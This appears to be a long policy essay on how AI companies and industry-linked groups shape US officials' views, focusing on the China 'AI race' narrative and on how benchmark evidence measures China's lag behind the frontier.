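In the midterms, one well-funded network supported AI safety rules and another opposed them, although the head of one pro-regulation group told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The people behind both networks have stakes in AI, and both networks promote the technology. Candidates therefore heard arguments for and against safety rules from networks that had little reason to ask whether AI was as powerful as its makers claimed.

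### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 to advise on AI and national defence. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. Its 15 members also included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google's cloud business. Former officials, researchers and investors filled most of the other seats.

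In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared to compete with China. It called for more federal money for AI research, a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sold cloud computing that a larger military AI programme would need.

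Schmidt also had personal investments at stake. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission, and that the public had no access to information about them. It found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules. He also held a large stake in Google's parent company, but that was predictable from his career. The start-up investments were a more serious problem because readers of the commission's report could not know which recommendations might help those companies.

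The commission also resisted outside scrutiny. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for the commission's records. The government argued that freedom-of-information law did not apply to the commission, but a federal judge rejected that argument in December. In June 2020 he ruled that the commission also had to follow the law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings and public papers. By then the commission had been meeting for more than a year and had published an interim report.

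The commission's defenders could reasonably say that only industry had the expertise. Commercial companies, rather than defence laboratories, pay for and carry out most AI development (Bowne, 2023, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*). A commission without them would have known less about what the technology could do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the resulting trap, in which policymakers who recognize their own ignorance seek expertise from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests.

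This defence works better for technical questions than for budgets. Running a cloud business may qualify someone to judge whether the Pentagon's computers can train a large model, but not especially to say that the Pentagon should spend five times as much on AI. Congress could have had the executives testify as experts and left the recommendations to members without a stake in them, or at least published the members' holdings.

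The commission had access to officials, and some of its ideas became policy. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, had worked on technology policy in the White House by then. But the restrictions reduced American chip companies' sales, so they are a poor example of industry getting what it wanted.

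The evidence on spending is weaker. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is well short of a five-fold rise, and it might have happened anyway. In December 2022 the Pentagon also gave cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which had executives on the commission. But they were also the obvious American suppliers, and the Pentagon had been planning a large cloud purchase since before the commission existed.

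The report may have had its most lasting effect on what officials took for granted. Bowne, a US military lawyer, starts his thesis from the commission's findings that the country risked falling behind and that the military lagged far behind the commercial sector in adopting AI. Both may be correct, but someone reading them in a government report could easily forget that executives of potential suppliers helped write it.

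### Hearings

Hearings are the most open of these channels. A witness speaks in public, competitors and critics can respond, and knowingly lying to Congress about a material fact is a crime. Legislators can ask for documents afterwards, but each has only a few minutes for questions and can do little in that time to check a forecast or a description of an unreleased model.

The public record lets officials notice when a company changes its position. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but a senator could quote the first statement and ask what they were, which would be much harder if he had made both statements in private.

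Altman's first appearance brought OpenAI a lot of attention and a reputation for openness to regulation. Congress never created the licensing agency he proposed, so he clearly gained access without getting the policy. This doesn't show whether he privately wanted it. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

At hearings, officials can also hear from company insiders whose testimony the company did not arrange. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings, including one on insiders' perspectives where former employees of AI companies and a former OpenAI board member testified.

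### Staff who change employers

People who move from an AI company to the government bring knowledge that a lobbyist could not convey in a meeting, such as how the company plans its training runs and which safety claims its own engineers doubt. This knowledge can make officials harder to mislead. But former employees can also bring the company's assumptions, which colleagues may not recognize as assumptions because they come from a fellow official.

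Donald Trump's White House took several of its AI advisers from the industry. Transformer lists Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale AI, which supplies data and software for AI systems, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had invested in several technology companies. The administration's policy has often matched what parts of the industry wanted, but this doesn't show that the advisers changed it, because a president who already favoured light regulation would probably have chosen advisers who agreed with him.

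People also move from government to companies, which gain contacts and a sense of how officials think. Wei and colleagues describe how Microsoft hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum, though it might have got both seats without him because of its size. Another interviewee recalled former government cybercrime officials speaking to Congress for a cryptocurrency exchange, and said they mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer. A listener without their experience would have trouble telling the two apart.

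The interviewees disagreed about how much this movement mattered in early 2024. Some thought it would become a major issue only after there were AI rules to interpret. At that point, a company might profit greatly from hiring the person who wrote them.

### Think tanks and fellowships

Many congressional offices have nobody who understands AI well, and outside funders have paid for experts to work there. In 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported a program that placed AI fellows in Senate offices. The office gets an expert for free. It can judge the fellow's work on a bill, but it may not notice if there are problems the fellow never raises.

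A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. That could reflect the funders' influence, or it could mean that people who understand a technology write better rules for it.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest philanthropic funder in this area. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has funded the RAND Corporation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the Horizon Fellowship, which places AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

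Critics say this network has pushed officials to worry more about future catastrophes and less about the harms AI already causes. They also point to its links with developers. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. A foundation can have strong views without having anything to sell, and officials may be less wary of it than of a company.

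Some of the sources on industry influence are also connected to this network. Transformer discloses in its article that Open Philanthropy is its main funder, and Wei was a fellow at RAND when the interview study appeared.

The evidence of influence on decisions is better here than for most of the lobbying. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including the requirement that developers report on their most powerful models. Transformer also cites a Wired report that traced the 2022 chip controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and a White House science office. In both cases, the people involved helped make the policy. They may have been right about what the country needed, and the reporting requirement gave the government information that developers might have preferred to keep private.

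### The government as customer and judge

A military or intelligence agency that buys an AI system can test it, which gives the agency much better evidence than a legislator gets from a briefing. The vendor can still choose a flattering demonstration, and a trial on clean data may be weak evidence of how the system will perform in a war. Besides revenue, the vendor gains a respected customer and detailed knowledge of what the agency will want next.

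Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, won military contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won a deal worth $249 million in 2022, according to Transformer. The chief executives of both companies have argued that the United States must stay ahead of its rivals in military AI. The dates don't fit well with the idea that these warnings won the contracts. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, gave his best-known warning to a House subcommittee in July 2023, the year after the deal. Palantir's $10 billion is the maximum value of a 2025 agreement that combined dozens of existing Army contracts, which means much of it continued work the company already had.

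The government buys from these companies but also decides whether their models are safe, whether they have broken the law and which products they may export. An official whose programme depends on one supplier has less reason to look hard for faults in its product, since finding them would mean having to explain the purchase. In 2024 the Pentagon hired Scale to develop ways of testing large language models for military use. Scale knew the subject well, but it was also selling in the market whose standard it was helping to set.

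Failures may also stay secret. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that governments and vendors both have reasons to say little about AI used in diplomacy, intelligence and security. Governments do not want rivals to learn where they use AI or how they test it, and they dislike admitting mistakes. Vendors do not want to lose sales, and their contracts may forbid disclosure. An unhappy customer in a commercial market might warn other buyers, but a government may want to keep a failure quiet as much as the vendor does.

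Pozniak and Sania screened almost 80,000 research records and found only 12 papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy. Governments may have done more testing in secret, which the search could not have detected. Those tests wouldn't help a legislator who can't see the results, or an allied government about to buy the same model.

Agencies can also become dependent on a supplier once their data and daily work run through its software. If replacing the supplier would take years, an agency can no longer credibly threaten to leave when it wants answers about a failure.

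Supplying the government does not guarantee a company leniency, however. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and eleven months later the Commerce Department put Fable 5 under export controls. Commerce may have found it easier to impose the controls because it had not signed the contract.

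## What companies have told Washington about China

American technology companies have cited China when asking for military contracts, public money, lighter regulation, and both tighter and looser export controls. Some of their claims had public evidence behind them, and others had very little.

The race narrative dates from 2017, according to Transformer. That July, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence and technology circles noticed at once. Officials could read the plan themselves, but they had no such way to check what Sam Altman of OpenAI began telling them that year.

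### The Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project"

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Altman had repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. When officials asked for his source, he answered "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, which summarizes The New Yorker's investigation. One official who looked into the claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a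 programme.

Altman may have believed a rumour, and a failed search can't prove that a secret project never existed. But he was asking for a great deal of money based on a claim he would not source. OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017, so it stood to gain a budget for computing power rather than a profit for shareholders. The officials handled the claim well by asking how he knew, and they had people who could look into it.

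OpenAI's leaders were also discussing what staff called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, a policy adviser, had suggested ways to avoid an arms race, including an international body for cooperation on AI safety. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly proposed that the company enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma, in which parties who each act in their own interest all end up worse off. Each government would have to fund OpenAI for fear that the others would.

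OpenAI called this account "ridiculous" and said that people had at most "batted around" ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. The New Yorker, which said it had reviewed documents from the time, maintained that the plan was real, that executives liked it, and that they dropped it only after employees talked about quitting. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, but the documents make it harder to dismiss the story as a former colleague's grudge. No government seems to have received an offer. The episode is mainly evidence that people inside a developer had already seen how they could use rivalry between states to fund AI.

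### Warnings that came with requests

The table gives five later examples from Transformer's history of the narrative. Two of them addressed the public or a state legislature, though federal officials almost certainly knew about them.

| Speaker | Audience | Claim about China | Policy sought | Commercial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mark Zuckerberg**, Facebook, 2018 | US Senate, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal | Americans would fall behind Chinese firms that had looser rules, for instance on facial recognition | Freedom to keep innovating | Facebook's use of personal data |
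| **Alexandr Wang**, Scale AI, 2023 | House Armed Services subcommittee | China was spending three times as much on AI | A larger military AI budget | Scale sold AI services to the Pentagon |
| **Stopsb1047.com**, a website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Californians and their legislators | A state safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill, which required safety tests | Andreessen Horowitz's holdings in AI companies |
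| **Wang**, January 2025 | President Trump, through a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post | China's AI capabilities were surging | A five-point plan to win the "AI War" | As in 2023 |
| **American Edge Project**, funded by Meta, 2025 | The public, through television and Facebook advertisements | State AI laws would let China surge ahead | No patchwork of state laws | Meta's cost of complying with them |

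Wang's spending figure does not match private investment, which Stanford University's AI Index put at $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China in 2023. Wang may have meant government or military spending, some of which China keeps secret. A legislator who took his figure to cover the whole industry would have wrongly concluded that China was outspending the United States.

Zuckerberg, who had been courting the Chinese government two years earlier, made a more reasonable point about facial recognition. Chinese companies did work under different rules, and the police were a large customer. The point was also convenient for him at a hearing about Facebook's handling of personal data.

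People who make the argument have been fairly open about why. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI start talking about beating the Chinese once he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that anyone could get something done by attaching the word China to it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says industry uses the race in the same way to oppose antitrust and privacy law.

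An official who hears that "the Chinese are ahead of us" still has to decide what to do, and companies have drawn opposite conclusions from the same event. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, took it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's AI order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that it made controls on chip exports more important. Nvidia has called the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's view of the controls matches its business, since Nvidia sells the chips, while Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers.

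### The commission that asked for a Manhattan Project

By the early 2020s, officials no longer depended on companies to hear about an AI race with China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry that China could gain a lasting advantage over the United States by reaching AGI first. Philanthropically funded researchers did as much as companies to spread this idea.

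Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission to report on China. In November 2024, the commission's first recommendation to Congress was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It wanted the government to offer multi-year contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give the project high priority for supplies.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's report gave no evidence for this. The report did describe heavy Chinese investment in AI and other advanced technologies, but a government can spend heavily on AI for factories, surveillance and weapons without trying to build AGI.

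Helberg was also advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. That is a conflict of interest, but it can't explain the whole recommendation, because most of the other commissioners came from government, policy research or trade. They may have believed what many people in Washington believed by then. An official who had doubted Altman in 2017 might have found the same claim easier to accept from a congressional commission, although the evidence was not obviously better.

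### What companies asked of the AI Action Plan

Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on a national plan for AI, and the major developers sent written responses. The publication Transformer found that OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. OpenAI cited competition with China to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and freedom to train on copyrighted material.

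OpenAI warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", a phrase quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Unlike the 2017 claim, this one has a documentary basis, since China's own plan set 2030 as the date for world leadership. It still falls well short of justifying OpenAI's conclusions. On copyright, for example, OpenAI argued that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not. Chinese developers may well worry less about American copyright. But newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI over its training data at the time, and the government could have kept developers supplied with data in other ways, such as by requiring them to buy licences.

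Anthropic supported the plan too, "as China advances its efforts to build powerful dual-use AI systems", meaning systems with both civilian and military uses. It asked for stricter chip controls, more government testing of models and a very large increase in electricity for AI. Google, which sells cloud services, wrote more generally of a "global AI competition" and asked for export rules that would not overburden American cloud companies.

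All three submissions assumed that the United States and China were in an AI race. An official reading them would have found some useful disagreement about export controls but almost none about China.

The finished plan, published in July 2025, begins by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of infrastructure and more military purchasing, much as several companies had asked. However, Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, weeks before the submissions came in, so he did not need the companies to persuade him to deregulate.

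Legislators also made the argument themselves. In May 2025 the Senate held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where members worried that the American lead was eroding fast, according to UTS (2025). At the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings, China had also served as an example of what to avoid. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* quotes a warning against copying China's regulations. Such a warning associates regulation with China even if the rules under discussion are nothing like China's.

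### Data centres and Chinese propaganda

Opponents of new data centres have become a problem for the whole industry, and some of its allies blame China. The head of the American Edge Project said that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated campaign to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that legislators who called for more regulation were falling for it. In June 2026 OpenAI published a report on a Chinese campaign about data centres.

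China does run covert influence campaigns, and OpenAI is well placed to notice when one uses its products. But OpenAI needs the data centres, and outsiders can't see the account records that its reports of this kind usually depend on. Officials would also need to know how many Americans the campaign reached and whether it changed anyone's mind. Residents have their own reasons to object to data centres, such as noise, water use and electricity bills. If officials took the campaign as proof that the opposition was Chinese, they would be dismissing their own voters on a developer's word.

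### The order Trump did not sign

On 21 May 2026, President Trump postponed the signing of an executive order on AI about three hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

The draft was mild. Developers could voluntarily give the government their most advanced models between 14 and 90 days before release (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing*, 2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorized mandatory licensing.

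The best-documented objection came from David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March. Earlier that week he had attended official briefings and reportedly said he would not oppose the testing scheme (Kahn 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). But on the morning of the ceremony he called Trump and reportedly warned that voluntary review would become licensing in practice, slow American companies down and hand China the lead. He also feared that a later administration would make the scheme compulsory.

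Semafor reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Zuckerberg helped talk the White House out of the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed Trump to shelve the order, according to PYMNTS. The press accounts give much less detail about what he and Zuckerberg said than about Sacks's arguments, too little to attribute Sacks's arguments about China to them.

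OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order. They had worked with government testers for some time and may have expected it to add little burden. Even a voluntary scheme could be awkward for a developer that had not planned to take part, because customters might ask why it had stayed out. Industry advocates also worried that slower releases would hurt profits, according to Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China*.

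*矽谷大老遊說 AI新行政命令 川普剎車* (張, 2026) reports that some White House security officials cited China as a reason to sign the order, warning that without a review, China and other adversaries could easily use new American models in devastating cyberattacks on the United States. Trump therefore heard that China would benefit whether or not he signed.

The two claims are about different dangers, and both could be true. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the order, grant that a 90-day wait is a real drawback in a fast-moving race. But a developer can keep training its next model while the government examines the last one. It would lose sales, and perhaps some research funding, though the wait would not set its research back by 90 days. How much even a short delay matters also depends on how large the American lead is, which Trump did not specify in his remark to reporters.

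China may not have been the main reason for the postponement. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation", and others in government and industry were arguing about why the Treasury should lead on cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that the order he signed on 2 June allows up to a month of vetting. The threat from China is unlikely to have changed much in the intervening 12 days. Either the shorter vetting period met the objection, or the decision depended largely on who had spoken to Trump last, as Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest is true of his AI policy generally.

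### "When the Chips are Down"

The most direct study of this history is *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces how the technology industry used the race narrative to promote policies including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's companion article in Transformer supports the argument with testimony, advertisements, policy submissions and interviews with China specialists. It concludes that the industry has overstated the race, and that the story of a race towards AGI misrepresents China's aims.

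Hashim edits Transformer, so the article does not independently confirm the paper. He is also the journalist Responsible Statecraft quotes as saying lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Transformer's main funder has links with Anthropic, but Liu still included Amodei among those who spread the narrative.

A history of this kind can establish who made an argument, to whom, and what they wanted, but it includes only cases in which companies mentioned China. To show that companies raise China mainly when it suits them, a researcher would need to compare those cases with a full sample of their lobbying, including meetings where China never came up. Showing that officials would have decided differently without the lobbying is even harder, because many American officials had their own reasons to fear China and, by Transformer's account of the Biden years, foundations and think tanks also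 played a large part.

Liu concedes that some people who promote the narrative sincerely believe it and have legitimate concerns, and that several Chinese chief executives say they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as writing that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and "in significant regards" remains one. He objects to the "stronger forms" of the narrative, in which China is trying to reach AGI first and use it to dominate the world. A company can exaggerate China's aims and still be right that Chinese competitors are gaining on it.

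### What China's plans and spending show

Chinese policy documents mostly treat AI as a way to improve the economy. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, focuses on getting AI into existing industries, partly to cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths" towards it.

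Translation adds some confusion, because the usual Chinese term for AGI means something closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". It can suggest a tool with many uses, while an American reading "AGI" would picture a machine that outthinks people.

China's spending is consistent with these documents. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings. The two figures do not cover exactly the same things, but that does not explain such a large difference. Liu also notes that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led AGI project would probably need to do.

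This evidence has limits. The Manhattan Project did not appear in American policy documents either, and a government can say one thing in an economic plan and another to its armed forces. Export controls have kept many advanced chips from Chinese developers, who may be spending little partly because they cannot buy the chips they want. If the controls ended, officials might learn that Beijing had wanted a larger programme all along.

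Some of China's actions also suggest that it sees AI as more than a tool for industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a plan by the Bank of China to put one trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, into AI, and a report that the authorities had told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States. Even if that advice was meant to protect commercial secrets, it suggests that Beijing considers them very valuable.

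The Chinese army has its own ambitions for AI. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and Chinese military writers have for years discussed using AI in command, targeting and unmanned weapons. None of this requires AGI, so an arms race in military AI could be under way even if the race to AGI is largely American.

Chinese aims may be changing as well. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal and AGI only a step towards it. Alibaba has shareholders and sells cloud services, so officials should discount Wu's forecast for the same reasons they would discount Altman's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to if the race narrative becomes widely accepted.

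The public evidence supports the claim that China wants to lead the world in AI and use it to strengthen its economy and military. It gives much less support to the claim that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI before the United States does. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

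### Why officials shouldn't dismiss the companies

The two countries are rivals, though critics of the narrative can make this too easy to forget. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes China as the United States' main competitor in AI, with state-backed industrial policy, leading technology companies and a large scientific workforce. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin agrees that the competition and the risks are real, but he thinks all-out acceleration could do more harm than the threat it addresses.

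Companies also know things that officials don't, because they compete with Chinese developers for customers, study their models and hire from the same pool of researchers. Some of what they report is fairly measured. In 2026 Altman told CNBC that Chinese technology companies were near the frontier in some areas and still behind in others, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’*. His company still gained from American concern about China, but this statement was much more specific than "I've heard things".

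Many of the speakers probably believe what they say. One test is whether they act on it when doing so costs them money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic may have gained some goodwill in Washington in return, but its willingness to lose that revenue is still evidence that it considered the Chinese threat more than a talking point.

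Companies may sincerely believe what they say about China and still be wrong, and people find it easy to believe in a danger that makes their own work important. Officials can judge a claim about China separately from the request that comes with it, because the request is often unjustified even if the claim is true. Even if China does intend to overtake the United States by 2030, OpenAI still needs a separate argument for why it should not have to pay for the books it trains on.

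## How far behind is China?

In the spring of 2026, the estimates available to American officials of how far China's best AI model trailed the frontier ranged from eight months to almost nothing. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own published results for the model implied a gap of about two months. Stanford researchers wrote in the 2026 AI Index that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026).

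Policy depends on how far behind China is. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them seemed to have a clear answer.

Other estimates cover a similar range. In May Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put another Chinese model about six months behind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months. By October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3% on one benchmark, according to The Business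 Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested the gap could be as much as nine months. The table adds some of the companies' own claims.

| Date | Who | Gap | Method | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | DeepSeek V3 close to American models 7 to 10 months older | His own judgement | Competes with DeepSeek and wants strict chip controls |
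| Nov 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "Nanoseconds" | None given | Wanted to sell chips to China |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek | About 2 months, by CAISI's reading | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Sells the model |
| Apr 2026 | Stanford AI Index | 2.7% in March | Best American model against best Chinese one | Sells no models, but striking findings bring attention |
| May 2026 | CAISI | 8 months | Nine benchmarks, two of them not public | Has a mandate to advance American AI |
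| May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, open against closed models | Index combining many benchmarks | Nonprofit that has done paid work for OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Z.ai | Coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Its own tests | Sells the model and has listed shares |
| July 2026 | CAISI | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking | As in May, with some changes | As in May |
| July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months, hacking only | 70 short tasks and simulated networks | Government body that sells no models |
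| Oct 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 3% | Scores on LiveBench | Sells research to investors |
| Nov 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Up to 9 months | None given | Sells advertising and subscriptions |

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have lagged US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Epoch's separate four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, whatever country they come from.

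### From scores to months

CAISI calculates the lag using item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to each of five subjects.

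On CAISI's published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. The American model closest in score to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

Two models rarely get the same score, so the analyst has to decide which ones to match. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three options: the next model above the Chinese one, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all the scores. The choice can change the estimated lag by months. In Epoch's data, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Matching it to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, puts it five months behind, while matching it to GPT-5, which scored 150, puts it more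 than eight months behind. A straight line between those two American models gives a lag of about seven months.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released three days later. Errors in the two scores probably go in the same direction, so the difference between them is likely to be more reliable than either score. Even so, "five months" is probably still too precise an estimate of the lag.

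Measuring the lag in months also hides sudden American advances. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 with an American model only 3.4 months older, although the best American model was already nine index points ahead. If an American company released a much better model tomorrow, the lag wouldn't immediately change, because it grows only as time passes without a Chinese model catching up. AISI similarly warns that its result can't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

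### Public tests and hidden tests

CAISI's results for V4 Pro vary a great deal from test to test.

| Benchmark | Task | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition maths | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 71% |
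| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Not this set | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 78% |

Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and estimates that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. But V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. A test's difficulty probably matters as well as whether it is private, since a test on which both models score 96% can't show which is better.

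Private tests can understate how good Chinese models are, because testers often run them through other companies' servers, which may make the models perform worse. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on the science questions, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain CAISI's result. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, while DeepSeek could decide what to report after seeing its scores.

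CAISI's parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI", so it isn't neutral about who should win. It is hard to say which way that would bias its estimate of China's lag, since either a small or a large gap can suit American companies. Results from Britain's AISI offer some reassurance. Like CAISI, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it found that GLM-5.2 matched the older Opus 4.5. But the two institutes work closely together, so they could share some mistakes.

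Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. In August, Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 trailed both models in Z.ai's own results on a different benchmark, which involves exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

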